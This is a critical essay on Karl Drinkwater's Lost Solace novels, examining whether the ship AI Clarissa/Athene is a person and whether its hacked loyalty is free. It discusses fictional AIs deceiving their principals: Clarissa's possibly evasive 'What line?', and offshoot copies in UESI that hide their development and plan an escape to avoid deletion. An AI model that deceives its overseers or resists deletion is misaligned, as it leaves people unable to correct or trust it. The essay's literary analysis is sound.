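# Karl Drinkwater's Lost Solace and its sentient warship AI, Clarissa

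## What is Lost Solace, and what happens in it?

*Lost Solace* is a science fiction thriller that the British author Karl Drinkwater self-published in October 2017. Its heroine, a soldier named Opal, deserts, steals an experimental military ship and flies it into deep space to search a derelict ship. Her only companion is the stolen ship's artificial intelligence, which she names Clarissa and which gradually changes from military equipment into something very like a person. Four more novels and six novellas have followed.

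Drinkwater is from Manchester and worked as a professional librarian for more than twenty-five years. Readers knew him mostly for horror when Lost Solace came out, though he has also written love stories and literary fiction. He publishes under the name Organic Apocalypse.

### How the book came about

Drinkwater started *Lost Solace* in November 2016, during National Novel Writing Month, an annual event in which people try to write a novel's worth of words in thirty days. He had finished his planned short stories but was still a few thousand words short of his target, so he began a space adventure for fun, and it kept growing. In his first notes, the hero was a shallow male treasure hunter who plundered derelicts with an armoured war droid.

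The AI changed even more than the hero did. Drinkwater recalled in So Many Books, So Little Time's *Q&A with Karl Drinkwater* (2018) that his notes had made it "sexless and emotionless", a tool for efficient killing, and that he had not decided whether it would turn out good or bad. When he began writing its dialogue, the lines came out odd and funny, with a hint of what might have been innocence or malice, and he kept them. The treasure hunter became Opal, and the droid became a high-tech suit and a spaceship, with Clarissa as the intelligence behind both.

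Sources differ slightly on the release dates. Jenna (2024), in *Book Review*, gives 15 October 2017 for the print and electronic editions, while Goodreads' *Lost Solace* page gives 31 October for the Kindle edition and Booktopia's *Lost Solace* listing gives the same date for the paperback. The dates for the audiobook, which Marisha Tapera reads in just under seven hours, are more than three years apart. Apple Books' *Lost Solace* entry gives 1 January 2019, and Jenna gives 25 April 2022. The earlier date must be right, because listeners reviewed Tapera's performance on Goodreads in January and February 2019. The 2022 date probably belongs to a later listing of the same recording.

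### The story

Ships in Opal's universe travel faster than light by crossing an alien realm called Null space, and some of them vanish there. A few of these Lost Ships eventually return, with their crews gone and their structure strangely altered. They are rumoured to contain horrors, as well as technology that could make a finder rich for life. Opal is particularly fascinated by the legend of the Oracle, a being that sometimes arrives with a returning ship and can answer any question about the past or the future.

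Opal Imbiana is a ward of the government, doing her compulsory military service, when she hears a rumour in a bar and goes absent without leave. She breaks into an experimental ship, hacks its AI to make it work for her, and flees. All this happens before the novel begins. Paige (2022) notes in *Lost Solace by Karl Drinkwater* that Drinkwater starts in the middle of the action and reveals the backstory slowly. In the opening scene Clarissa, the ship's AI, wakes Opal from cryosleep and makes her a meal. They have reached a remote nebula containing a Lost Ship, an apparently abandoned luxury liner that is sinking towards a neutron star, the small, extremely dense remnant of a dead star. Opal has to board the liner, search it and get off before it falls in.

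John Folk-Williams, in SciFi Mind's *The Lost Solace Series by Karl Drinkwater*, gives the fullest account of what happens next. Alien weapons rise out of the liner's hull as Opal approaches, and she only just avoids them. Inside, she makes her way through corridors and trap-like rooms towards the bridge, wearing an armoured suit that recycles her air and water and makes her stronger and faster, while Clarissa feeds her information. One reader on NetGalley's *Lost Solace* page describes flesh that has grown over the walls, turrets that sprout from it wherever an attack would do most damage, and monsters that emerge from it to hunt anyone aboard. Brian Clegg (2017), in *Lost Solace (SF)*, admired these "elegantly nasty touches" but thought Opal and the AI took far too long to realise something fairly obvious about the liner.

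By then a warship has caught up with them. It belongs to the UFS, the authoritarian government whose military built the stolen ship, and its captain wants the AI back. He sends marines into the liner after Opal, and after dealing with them she has to fight the warship itself. Readers judge her conduct differently. Mike, a reviewer on Goodreads, liked that she keeps offering to leave peacefully without harming anyone, an offer the military never accepts. Clegg found it easy to sympathise with her but also called her "enough of a psychopath" to kill hundreds of people without much distress. Both views can be true. Clarissa helps with the killing, which also matters when judging the friendship at the centre of the book.

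At one point Opal nearly dies. The AI shares the experience, which eventually leads it to give up the name Clarissa for that of the goddess Athene. Reviewers don't reveal exactly how the battle with the warship ends, but Opal evidently wins or at least gets away. Mike writes that she defeats better-equipped and more experienced officers, and according to the blurb on the Alliance of Independent Authors' *Chasing Solace* page, she escapes.

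Drinkwater reveals only near the end that Opal is searching for her younger sister, who disappeared as a child aboard a ship that never came back. Opal was never after money, and the Oracle was a means of finding her sister. In *Lost Solace by Karl Drinkwater*, jmkemp explains that the title refers to the *Solace*, the ship Opal is looking for. She had hoped that the liner was the *Solace* or held some clue to it. Lost Ships return without their people, so a wreck alone would presumably not have been enough for her, which would explain the appeal of a being that can answer questions. On Goodreads, Mike had worked out the secret from clues long before the reveal, while Elena Alvarez Dosil wished for more hints to keep her going.

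Opal does not find her sister. She leaves with coordinates from an alien artefact, and with a stowaway on board whose presence Drinkwater does not resolve. Several reviewers found the ending abrupt, and Clegg complained that it felt more like a lead-in to the next book than a conclusion.

### Two voices and a countdown

Clegg calls the novel a "two hander", a theatre term for a play with two actors. The marines do not speak, and a major appears only in a couple of short video calls, so nearly all the conversation is between Opal and Clarissa. The action takes place in near real time, over 27 chapters arranged as a countdown. Opal spends most of it shut in her suit. She sees the inside of the liner, and Clarissa tells her what is happening in the space around it.

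The reader mostly knows Clarissa as Opal does, by what the AI says and does over a communication link. Alina, a Goodreads reviewer, noticed some passages from the AI's own point of view. They must be brief, because another reviewer there, Alex, remembered the whole book as being told from Opal's. But they matter more than their length suggests to the question of what Clarissa is, because in writing them Drinkwater grants that the AI has a point of view.

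When So Many Books, So Little Time asked about *Event Horizon* and *Alien*, Drinkwater called both films "definite influences", more for their ideas than for their events. In *Event Horizon* (1997), a rescue crew boards a ship that vanished on a faster-than-light voyage and has come back changed, which is nearly the premise of the Lost Ships. In *Alien* (1979), a crew must outwit a creature it cannot understand, while Mother, the ship's computer, carries out secret company orders that endanger the crew. Readers who associate Clarissa with Mother will expect a betrayal, and for a good while Drinkwater does little to rule one out.

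Drinkwater also had a classical model for Opal. He told the same blog that she is a Greek hero, part Achilles and part Odysseus, and "a mortal Athena", so he connected the goddess with the human heroine as well as with the AI that takes the goddess's name. One reviewer was reminded of Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang*, in which a human brain runs a starship, and Indie Story Geek's *Lost Solace* page recommends the book to people who like the sentient ships in Brandon Sanderson's *Skyward* novels. Unlike Drinkwater's AI, McCaffrey's ship was born human, so nobody has to wonder whether she could have a mind.

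### The rest of the series

Drinkwater first described *Lost Solace* as the opening of a trilogy. It outgrew the plan. Fantastic Fiction's *Karl Drinkwater* page lists these titles:

- **Novels:** *Lost Solace* (2017), *Chasing Solace* (2019), *Hidden Solace* (2022), *Raising Solace* (2022), *Finding Solace* (2023)
- **Lost Tales of Solace, the novellas:** *Helene* (2019), *Grubane* (2020), *Clarissa* (2021), *Ruabon* (2021), *Afua* (2024, with Christoffer Petersen), *Uesi* (2025)

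The novels tell one continuous story. In *Chasing Solace*, Opal boards a second Lost Ship, a vast alien slaughterhouse, and by the end she has rescued her sister, according to Stephanie Jane in *A compelling read*. *Hidden Solace* opens with Opal in solitary confinement, separated from her sister again. By the fifth book Opal, her sister and Athene are free and looking for a home. Of the novellas, *Helene* is the most relevant here because it tells how the AI developed before the theft. Some people read it first.

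### Reception

By March 2026 the novel had 399 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of about 4.1 out of five. Of these, 154 gave it five stars and 159 gave it four, together 78 per cent; 65 gave three, 14 gave two and 7 gave one. The reception is warm, but the sample is small and rather friendly, as many of the written reviews come from people who got free copies through NetGalley, a blog tour or the author.

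The Self-Published Science Fiction Competition began its first round in 2021 with 300 books, which the organisers divided among ten teams of judges, according to Fantasy-Faction, one of the participants. Each team cut its thirty books to ten and sent three forward. File 770's *Self-Published SF Competition 2021* lists *Lost Solace* among the thirty semi-finalists, as one of the File 770 team's picks. A different team judged it in 2022. Paige, writing for herself and not for that team, gave it eight out of ten and praised how much tension Drinkwater gets from so short a book. It did not reach the final, and S. A. Tholin's *Iron Truth* won the competition.

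The most common complaint is that the action leaves no room for anything else. Alina wanted to know more about the world and its history. Alvarez Dosil thought there was only enough plot for a novella. A reader called Terri stopped at 14 per cent, frustrated that so much was strange and so little was explained. Another, Bandit, finished the book but found it "one prolonged action sequence". Alex agreed but minded less, because a reader who knows little shares Opal's sense of walking into the unknown. Drinkwater gave a similar defence to So Many Books, So Little Time, saying that he did not want to weigh down the first book with exposition and that the reader lacks answers because Opal does.

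This seems a reasonable choice for pacing, but it means the first novel has little information on some of the things a reader might most want to know about Clarissa, such as why the military built such a mind and what rules govern it. The later books and the novellas are often more useful on those questions.

### Sentience and personhood

In the legend of the Oracle, Drinkwater uses "a sentience" to mean any intelligent creature, as science fiction often does. Philosophers generally use "sentience" more narrowly, to mean the capacity to have experiences such as fear or pain. A thermostat processes information about a room's temperature, but nobody supposes that it feels the cold. Drinkwater lists whether a machine can feel things as a human does among the questions he wanted to raise in the book, and that is a question about sentience in the philosophers' sense. Clever conversation does not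 settle it, because a machine might produce the words "I am afraid" whether or not it felt any fear.

Personhood has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In ethics, a person is a being whose interests count for its own sake. If Clarissa is a person in this sense, wiping the AI's memory would wrong Clarissa as well as costing the owner an expensive machine. In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties. A company is a legal person because it can own a building and be sued, even though it has no feelings. The reverse was true under slavery, when the law horrifically treated people as property even though they felt everything their owners felt.

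So answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The warship's captain regards Clarissa as stolen equipment, which is a claim about ownership and has to be judged separately from what the AI can feel. Alex, in the Goodreads review, raised the moral question of why a mind that can think, question and want to live should matter less than a human one because it is made of code.

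## What makes Clarissa a person in the story?

Alex's question is based on the assumption that Clarissa really can think, question and want to live. Drinkwater builds that impression gradually, mostly through dialogue, and the AI's name is one of the things it most wants to talk about.

### The gap of 165 seconds

Before Opal reaches the liner's hull, the AI asks why she calls it Clarissa when its official designation is ViraUHX. She replies that its voice reminded her of someone. The AI sees that this can't be true, because Opal had already renamed it 165 seconds before she played it a sample of this voice and asked it to copy it. "It must be the other way round," the AI tells her, and it guesses that the voice in the sample belonged to somebody called Clarissa. Opal says only "Presumably", and the AI answers, in the passage that Alina quoted on Goodreads, "I think you are being obtuse on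 purpose."

A simple program could have caught the contradiction between the two times in the log, but the AI's inferences from it are more impressive. Without being asked, it works out from two facts about its own past that there must be another Clarissa, someone Opal has never mentioned. It also realizes that Opal understands the question and is dodging it. Psychologists call this ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others "theory of mind", and children take years to develop it fully. Opal is indeed hiding her sister, and the AI has worked out part of the secret long before Drinkwater reveals it to the reader.

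### Jokes, questions and a wish to live

The AI's humour is harder to interpret. When it asks why Opal has believed in Lost Ships for so long, she says it was a gut feeling. "Stomach bacteria have no correlation to mental activity," it objects. This could be a deadpan joke or a machine misunderstanding an idiom. Most reviewers find the AI witty. Nerdish Mum, another Goodreads reviewer, calls it "just a little bit sassy", and Becca McCulloch (2024) writes in *Review: Lost Solace* that the AI in this world is so real that it has "mastered humor and cruelty".

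Opal can't always tell either. When the AI mentions that it has been thinking about the hack she used to take control of it, she orders it to forget that line of inquiry. "What line?" it asks. She wonders whether this is humour, honesty or subterfuge. If it is a joke, the AI understands the order and is making fun of it. If it is honest, the AI has lost a thought about its own past because Opal told it to. If it is subterfuge, the AI still has the thought and is hiding it. These readings imply very different minds, but in all of them the AI was curious about itself, because it was already wondering what had been done to it when Opal gave the order.

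The wish to go on existing is the least certain of the signs of personhood that Alex includes. Any navy would want its warships to avoid destruction, and a program can dodge missiles without wanting to live. An AI that minded the thought of its own end even when its survival served no military purpose would be better evidence. In the first novel, Drinkwater comes closest to that in the scene where Opal nearly dies.

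### From Clarissa to Athene

In the SciFi Mind review, Folk-Williams describes the scene in which Opal nearly dies as one of the most dazzling in the book. Clarissa feels the "death-like experience" with her and briefly takes on Opal's identity. Both come out changed, in what Folk-Williams calls a kind of rebirth. The AI eventually sheds the identity Opal gave it and appears as the goddess Athene.

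The scene matters because, when Opal collapses, the AI apparently loses the boundary between itself and her for a moment, and when it gets the boundary back it no longer accepts the self it had before. The AI already assists Opal through her suit, so it could plausibly have followed her collapse as a doctor follows a patient's on a monitor, without starting to think of itself as the patient.

Opal had based the AI's earlier self on her sister, giving it her sister's name and then a matching voice, presumably from a recording. The girl was ten when she vanished, according to *Clarissa (SF)* (2021), a review of the novella about her disappearance. Michael Hicks, on Goodreads, noticed that the audiobook's narrator makes the AI sound "very young, almost childish", and thought this brought out the relationship well. It is also rather sad that Opal crosses space talking to an imitation of the child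 she is looking for.

Clarissa's role as a stand-in for Opal's sister is a problem for her standing as a person, because a stand-in matters for the sake of somebody else. Opal's devotion to the AI could be mainly devotion to her sister, and finding the sister would then make the AI redundant. When the AI gives up the name and becomes Athene, she also gives up that role, so Opal can only care about her for her own sake. Folk-Williams thinks Opal does, and describes the pair at the end as family as well as allies. The change also frees the name for the sister. Drinkwater's 2021 novella *Clarissa* is about her, and he acknowledged that it had no real AI element.

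The AI's new name, Athena, looks like a deliberate choice, as Drinkwater studied Classics at university, specialising in Ancient Greek. In the *Odyssey*, Athena protects Odysseus on his way home, often disguised as somebody else, much as the AI helps Opal under another person's name. But a sceptic could argue that the AI has swapped one borrowed identity for another, since it was briefly Opal and then takes the name of the goddess to whom Drinkwater compared her.

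This seems too harsh. People also form themselves out of those they love, and nobody concludes that they lack selves of their own. Neither the military nor Opal chose the AI's name, Athene. In the sequel, Opal and Athene face a warship run by Athene's AI twin, which is distinctly male in manner, tries to win by seduction and may be even more advanced. If two AIs so closely related can turn out so differently, their design does not determine who they are.

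### An invention that got out of hand

Drinkwater did not plan Clarissa's character, and his first notes describe the machine as a companion robot. In a January 2018 interview with So Many Books, So Little Time, he recalled that its odd dialogue was "irresistible to me as a writer", so he let it continue and "the AI began to define herself". During his answer, he starts to call the machine "her". He added that its moral character was a "revelation" that "just happened".

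Writers often talk like this about their characters, and Drinkwater described Opal in almost the same words. But his account also affects what Clarissa's dialogue can show about her, because he wrote at least some of it before he knew what sort of mind she had. If he could read his own dialogue as either innocent or malicious, a reader who finds proof of kindness in it is probably relying on later events. He did say that he rewrites many times, so he may have settled some of the ambiguity afterwards, though "What line?" suggests that he left plenty of it in.

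Clarissa's personality surprised Drinkwater, and he later gave it a history in the novella *Helene*. In it, the AI develops its individuality through conversations with a specialist in socialising AIs (Clegg, 2019, *Helene (SF)*).

### Intelligence, self-awareness and feeling

Some of these signs show intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems. The deduction about the name is enough to show that Clarissa has a great deal of it, and the AI also helps a former low-ranking soldier beat a warship.

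Self-awareness, in a modest sense, means knowing what one is, what has happened to one and how one's own states differ from other people's. The scenes show this kind of self-awareness in Clarissa about as well as scenes can. Clarissa knows its designation, remembers how it got its voice and wonders about the hacking. Taking a new name requires more self-awareness, because the AI must compare what it has been with what it wants to be.

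Clarissa's human manner is poor evidence that the AI has feelings, because Opal ordered part of that manner. She played the AI a voice sample, and it copied the voice. If that voice sounds hurt or affectionate, it is a skilled imitation of a human being, and there may or may not be hurt or affection behind it. The near-death scene is the main exception, because it is about an experience rather than a clever remark. Even there, an outside observer would know only that the AI reported feeling what Opal felt.

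Readers have mostly not worried about whether Clarissa is a person. Nerdish Mum saw the AI become its own "person" and recognised things from her own friendships in its friendship with Opal. Stephanie Jane, in *Great start to the series*, felt that both leads were like "genuine women". Jenna warned that the book will make readers "mourn simulations". These reactions reflect well on the writing, but they don't establish whether Clarissa feels anything, since readers also cry over human characters who never existed.

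A good reply to these doubts is that Clarissa is a character in a novel, where the narrator's word is normally final. If Drinkwater writes as narrator that the AI was frightened, then it was frightened in that universe, and objecting that it might only have been processing data makes no sense. The brief passages from the AI's viewpoint in the first book are therefore better evidence than any amount of dialogue. The sequel has more of them. Clegg (2019), in *Chasing Solace (SF)*, mentions a couple of chapters from Athene's viewpoint, preferred them to most of the chapters about Opal's struggle with the Lost Ship, and hoped for a whole book with Athene as the main character.

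The reply holds only if those passages give Clarissa experiences as well as a position from which to observe. A novelist could write a chapter from a security camera's viewpoint, and nobody would conclude that the camera had feelings. Folk-Williams's account of the near-death scene, in which Clarissa *feels* what happens to Opal, suggests that Drinkwater does give her experiences. He also advertised the 2021 collected edition with a blurb about "a sentient AI military craft", but this is weaker support because science fiction uses "sentient" loosely. Together, these make it reasonable to read Clarissa as a being that feels.

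Opal can't read the narration, so none of this helps her. She faces what philosophers call the problem of other minds, which also arises between humans because nobody has direct access to anyone else's experience. A line from *Lost Solace* that readers added to Drinkwater's Goodreads page begins "We all have a black box inside us", and goes on to suggest that a far more powerful being may one day open it, understand it and judge us by it. People infer what others feel partly by analogy. Another person has the same kind of nerves and flinches at the same things, so they probably feel the same pain. Opal can't reason like that about a warship. She has to judge it by its conduct, and the best evidence is conduct she didn't ask for, such as the AI's decision to stop being Clarissa.

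Alex, who reviews for the blog Spells & Spaceships, asks about minds made of code but assumes the AI is self-aware, which leaves aside the problem of evidence. It is then hard to see why the material should matter. If two beings suffer equally, one's suffering is no milder because it has circuits instead of neurons. But the abilities Alex lists, which are thinking, questioning and wanting to live, do not obviously include suffering. Some philosophers hold that only a being with feelings can be harmed, so a self-aware machine with no experiences would have no more moral claim than a calculator. Others would say that destroying a machine that truly wants to continue wrongs it by frustrating that desire, whether or not it feels anything. Clarissa probably has a moral claim on either view, but Drinkwater's later AIs are harder cases.

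### The offshoots

The novella *UESI*, which Apple Books' *UESI* (2025) dates to 26 January 2025, gives Athene power over other AIs. She and another AI, the two most advanced in the universe, want to rescue a friend from powerful enemies. The friend is probably Opal, since in the blurb for Drinkwater's *Raising Solace* Athene vows to come for her and to destroy anything in the way. To find a plan, the two AIs create millions of offshoots, which are restricted copies of themselves. Each offshoot does one job, such as generating ideas, and the AIs can delete it afterwards. In the blurb for *UESI*, Drinkwater writes, "No one gives a second's thought to software. It's just a tool."

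Athene had made such copies before. In *Chasing Solace*, a limited version of the AI runs in Opal's suit and talks to her when she can't reach the ship. Folk-Williams describes an offshoot, presumably the same one, named Aegis after the goddess's shield, that keeps Opal company in a very strange place. Unlike the millions of copies in *UESI*, which are a workforce, Aegis is a named companion.

Two of the offshoots become sentient. A reviewer quoted in The Indie Author Bookstore's *UESI* explains that they hide their development and plan an escape to avoid being deleted. Drinkwater tells the story entirely through dialogue, optical illusions and pictures built from keyboard characters. Without narration, the reader has to judge the offshoots by what they say to each other, much as Opal judged Clarissa by what she said. Their secrecy adds a difficulty that Opal did not have to consider with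 her talkative ship. Besides claiming feelings it does not have, a machine may hide feelings it does have, especially if showing them would get it deleted.

Athene is hard to excuse because these two offshoots want to survive, and their maker does not share that wish. Ending an offshoot that exists to produce one idea might not be murder, since it could be more like a passing thought than a person, but that defense fails once the offshoot wants something its maker does not. Carelessness does more harm when there are many copies. If each copy had only a one-in-a-million chance of becoming sentient, ten million copies would produce about ten sentient beings, and anyone who deleted all the copies without checking would destroy them.

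Athene also has less excuse than Opal would have had. Opal had to guess about a mind quite unlike her own, but the offshoots are cut-down copies of Athene and its partner. Athene can therefore use the argument from analogy that failed for Opal, since it knows from experience that military software can become a person. The quoted reviewer admires the final twist and calls Athene "a twisted genius", which suggests Athene may understand more about the two fugitives than they realise. If so, it made them deliberately and let them believe they were about to die.

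## Is Clarissa's loyalty to Opal freely given?

If Clarissa is a person, Opal has done something rather terrible to it. During the theft, she broke into the AI's mind and changed which side it was on. Everything it does for her in the novel comes after that, including the jokes and the killing, so it is hard to tell whether Clarissa is her friend or a machine she successfully tampered with.

### What the hack did

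The hack takes place before the first chapter, so readers have to infer it from its effects. The main effect is that a military ship that should have raised the alarm instead carries its thief across space. According to errantdreams, a reviewer on the book-tracking site StoryGraph, Opal also blocked off some of the AI's memories. Opal worries that it will recover them, remember whom it works for and kill her. She also chose its new name and its voice, although she only had to ask for the voice.

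The hack also enhanced the AI. Cheryl, a reviewer on Goodreads, writes that Opal finds this out after waking from cryosleep, so Opal probably did not intend it. The size of the improvement is unclear. Sharon Goodwin, also on Goodreads, calls Clarissa a sixth-generation AI, while Folk-Williams, in SciFi Mind's *Hidden Solace by Karl Drinkwater*, calls it "a level seven machine". Perhaps Clarissa went up a grade, but the two labels may come from different scales.

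The original AI can evidently still surface, since Michael Hicks mentions that the audiobook's narrator has a separate voice for "Clarissa's unhacked default AI mode". He doesn't say when this mode appears or whose side it takes. In *Helene*, the AI becomes an individual through its conversations with a specialist before it meets Opal. The memories Opal blocked may well include that friendship, in which case she took away part of a person to get the ship.

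### The order to forget

Opal's block is incomplete. The AI still knows its military designation and that somebody hacked it, so it can still ask about the hacking. When Opal orders it to forget the subject, it replies, "What line?" How far she can trust it depends on whether that reply is honest, joking or deceptive.

If the AI was being honest, the order really did remove the thought, and Opal is safe for as long as the hack holds. But it would make little sense to call the AI loyal, because it could not be disloyal, and Opal would have wronged it a second time to avoid an awkward conversation.

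If the AI was joking, Opal's control is weaker than she assumed. This is less worrying than it sounds, because an AI planning to turn on her would be foolish to show her that it can ignore orders.

Subterfuge would be much worse. Opal could no longer take comfort when the AI obeyed an order, since it might only be waiting for a good moment. She can't settle the matter by asking either, because a deceitful AI would also say that it had been joking.

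So the answer that would make Opal safest would leave her without a friend. A kinder possibility is that the AI sees that the subject frightens her and drops it out of tact.

Opal is less charitable. In the passage that Alina quoted, she feels at times as if she has made "a deal with the devil". As errantdreams notes, she even worries about the AI's growing sense of humour, because it could mean that the AI is unstable. The friendlier Clarissa becomes, the more Opal suspects that the hack is failing. A line from the novel on Goodreads' *Lost Solace Quotes* page defines command as "knowing the minds of those below you". By that standard Opal hardly commands Clarissa, who understands her rather well.

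### From orders to alliance

Opal depends on the AI from the start. Another StoryGraph reviewer, karlou, recalls that when Clarissa wakes Opal, it tells her that her burns have healed, though she has lost some nerve endings. Opal had been lying injured and unconscious aboard a warship whose mind she had altered. Clarissa could easily have killed her but didn't, which is what one would expect from either a friend or a successfully hacked machine.

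The warship's arrival gives Opal and Clarissa a common enemy. If Opal loses, she faces a court martial and Clarissa goes back to the military, which would presumably undo the hack and perhaps erase much of Clarissa. Clarissa therefore has a selfish reason to help, which makes her an ally but not necessarily a friend. Hicks thinks the relationship begins as a fight for survival and deepens into mutual admiration. Drinkwater described it in *Karl Drinkwater four way interview* (2017) as "a truly-forming relationship", which suggests that he did not think of it as something Opal had installed.

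Opal's worst fear is what the AI will do if it remembers its employer. The pursuit also tests this fear, because an AI that deduced her sister's existence from two timestamps can surely work out who owned it when a military ship comes to take it back. From then on, ignorance can't explain why it helps her. The hack still could, if it changed what the AI wants as well as what it remembers.

Then Opal nearly dies and Clarissa feels it with her. Drinkwater has wished for something similar among humans. Offered three wishes in The Haphazardous Hippo's *The Hippo Hangs Out . . . . with Karl Drinkwater* (2018), he used the first to make people feel any pain they caused, adding, "I don't see the point of free will if it leads to suffering." Although he was not talking about Clarissa, the remark suggests that he cares more about whether a being is compassionate than about whether it chose to be,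 and a reader who agrees with him will find the hack less troubling. The scene also gives Clarissa a reason to care about Opal apart from her orders, and we don't usually think less of a human friendship because it began when one person saw the other suffer.

### Imposed or endorsed?

The generous reading is that Opal imposed the loyalty and Clarissa later came to endorse it. People often come to endorse commitments they never chose. Most children, for example, love their families and would choose them if they could. Some philosophers think freedom requires only this kind of endorsement, so that a desire is someone's own if, on reflection, they are glad to have it.

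But a good enough hack could produce the gladness too. Imagine a scientist who secretly rewires a man's brain so that he adores the scientist and approves of that adoration whenever he thinks about it. The man would pass the test of reflection, but few people would call his devotion free. Clarissa might be in the same position, and it could not find out just by examining its own feelings.

Changing the hack and seeing whether the loyalty lasted would give better evidence. If the AI recovered its memories, or its default mode took over, and it still chose Opal, the generous reading would be almost certain. It would also help to know whether the loyalty depends on how Opal behaves. A friend who discovered that Opal was using them would be hurt and might leave, so if the AI stayed equally devoted however badly she treated it, its loyalty would look much more like programming.

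The novels contain some evidence that the AI's loyalty is freely given. Opal gave it a name and a new allegiance at around the same time, and when it becomes Athene it drops the name but keeps the allegiance, so it can reject at least some of what she gave it. By the second book it is also rebuilding itself. Goodwin, reviewing *Chasing Solace* on Goodreads, says that Athene has made upgrades and modifications in response to the first Lost Ship. An AI that can redesign itself should be able to find and remove a hack by a former low-ranking soldier. The hack could still have left it with no wish to look, but Opal would have to be an extraordinarily good hacker to achieve that, and she apparently did not even foresee that her work would improve the AI.

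The generous reading is therefore more likely by the end of the first novel, but it does not excuse Opal, because someone who comes to love their kidnapper's cause was still kidnapped. It is not clear from reviewers' accounts whether Opal ever restores the memories or apologises for taking them.

### Opal's desertion

Opal has also broken an allegiance she never really chose. She grew up as a ward of the government and deserted the UFS during compulsory service. In his Gumroad blurb for *Hidden Solace (Book 3)*, Drinkwater calls her a hero, a traitor and a deserter. Goodwin thought a senior officer's appearance in the first book raised the question of whether to follow what you know to be true or submit to the hierarchy.

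Opal deserts the government, but she does it out of deep loyalty to her sister. Drinkwater told So Many Books, So Little Time that one of the questions he wanted to ask was how far somebody will go to keep a promise.

The comparison makes the theft look better in one way, since the military had no stronger claim on the AI than on Opal. Neither had been asked whether to serve. But Opal changed her own mind about the UFS and then changed the AI's without giving it a choice. She could have told it the truth and invited it to desert with her. She presumably didn't because that would have been dangerous and might well have failed, but she still at first treated the AI much as the government had treated her.

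### The people they kill

Other people suffer for Opal and Clarissa's devotion to each other. Clegg complains that Opal kills hundreds without much distress, and Opal's own history makes that complaint more serious. Military service is compulsory in her world, so some of the marines and crew she kills may be conscripts who had no more choice about being there than she once did.

Mike's review, also on NetGalley, gives the best defence of Opal, which is that she repeatedly tries to persuade the military to let her go before she fights. These offers count in her favour, because she doesn't want the deaths and the officers could prevent them by turning round. But she intends to keep the stolen ship, so to the captain she is a thief offering not to shoot anyone who lets her leave with it. Mike hoped that her refusal to follow rules would eventually become a liability.

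Other reviewers see more conscience in Opal than Clegg does. Alex liked that she has to make horrible decisions that many heroes conveniently escape, and errantdreams describes her hesitating to shoot the first creatures on the liner in case they are friendly. Jenna says she is ready to "rack up a body count" because aliens and marines are hunting her. In *Chasing Solace*, according to Lel Budge on Goodreads, she finds robots operating on people who have failed the state's purity tests, and wants to save them even though she has come only for supplies. Clegg's word "psychopath" is too strong for someone who can care about strangers, even if she cares far more about her sister and will kill for her.

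Clarissa helped Opal kill hundreds of people on the side it used to serve, and its share of the blame depends on whether the hack left it able to refuse. If it could not refuse, it was a weapon and the deaths are Opal's responsibility. Readers who want the friendship to be real have to believe that Clarissa's loyalty was free, which means accepting that it helped knowingly and is partly responsible for the deaths.

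### A rival and a rescue

The Goodreads blurb for *Chasing Solace* includes the question of whether a human and an AI can "ever truly trust each other". Drinkwater puts both Opal and Athene under strain. The Behrg, a horror writer who reviewed the book on Goodreads, most enjoyed the change in their relationship, with conflict "hitting in multiple and unexpected layers". An assassin follows Opal through the second Lost Ship, backed by a warship that Athene's male twin controls. The assassin and the twin work together as Opal and Athene do, but for the other side.

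The twin is useful evidence because its design is nearly the same as Athene's and Opal never hacked it. It hunts Opal, so the hack or the friendship must have made some difference to Athene. The twin also offers Athene an alternative to Opal, a mind of Athene's own kind that is at least Athene's equal, and according to SciFi Mind, Athene resists the seduction. This is the first clear case of somebody competing for Athene's loyalty and losing. The evidence would be stronger if the twin weren't an enemy, since Athene could reject an enemy without being devoted to Opal.

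In *Hidden Solace*, an egomaniacal AI called VigMAX wants to dominate Athene in what Folk-Williams calls his "twisted idea of a love relationship". VigMAX is probably the twin from the second book. Both are male and want Athene, and the twin was still undefeated at the end of that book, since one Goodreads reviewer hoped Athene would get to kick "a digital avatar" somewhere painful in the third. The name also looks like a military designation, like ViraUHX. But Folk-Williams, who reviewed both novels, introduces VigMAX only as "another AI", so the identification is unconfirmed. One Goodreads reviewer of *Hidden Solace* dismissed the contest as "laughable mythology posing as AI 'battles'".

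This reflects uncomfortably on Opal, who also began by taking possession of this AI and reshaping it to suit herself. Her captor, Aseides, then tries to do the same to her. He tortures her to find out where Athene is, and explains his method: "Once you take away all hope you can replace it with fresh concepts". This is close to hacking a human. Opal pretends to cooperate while she collects information and plans her escape, the kind of subterfuge she once feared from Clarissa. Her jailers tell her that Athene is dead, but she refuses to believe it. By now the loyalty is mutual, and Opal is suffering because of hers.

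Athene is out of contact, receives no orders and could go anywhere, yet it spends the book trying to find Opal. At the end it vows to rescue her, in a passage that Drinkwater reprints in the blurb for *Raising Solace*. Just after announcing that anything in its way will be "neutralised", it says, "Please, my precious Opal, hold on just a bit longer." The tenderness is persuasive, but the threat is a little alarming, because a hack that made Opal's safety the AI's highest goal might produce the same speech. However, Athene does not simply carry out Opal's wishes. Stephanie Jane, in *I love this series!*, notes that Opal's spontaneity keeps frustrating Athene's intricate plans, but that their relationship grows stronger with each book.

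Athene also stays with Opal after the original mission is over. Opal stole the ship to find her sister, and according to Fable's blurb for *Finding Solace*, Opal has found and freed her. A tool would have served its purpose by then, but Drinkwater considers Athene and the two sisters a family looking for a home.

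## How does the state in the story treat machine minds?

UFS officers regard Opal as a deserter and Athene as a stolen weapon, not as a family, and they keep hunting both. *Lost Solace* is sometimes described as being about an illegally sentient AI, which would mean that the AI was breaking the law just by having a mind. A state with such a law would be much stranger than one trying to recover its ship.

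### What is actually illegal

The crimes described in the blurbs and reviews are Opal's desertion and her theft of a warship. The blurb on Fable's *Lost Solace Five Book Edition* says she has "stolen a sentient AI military craft", so the offence is the theft, and "sentient" only describes the craft. Reviewers on Goodreads call the ship or its AI stolen, experimental and hacked, but none calls it forbidden or mentions a rule against machine sentience. No such law can be confirmed.

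Drinkwater's novellas make a general ban on sentient machines unlikely, though he could have included one in a passage that nobody quotes. In *Helene*, the UFS military hires an expert to help the AI develop. The publisher's description on Fable's *Grubane* page also calls the mind of another UFS warship "sentient". A government that outlawed sentient machines would be unlikely to install them in its own cruisers, though it might still forbid everyone else to have one.

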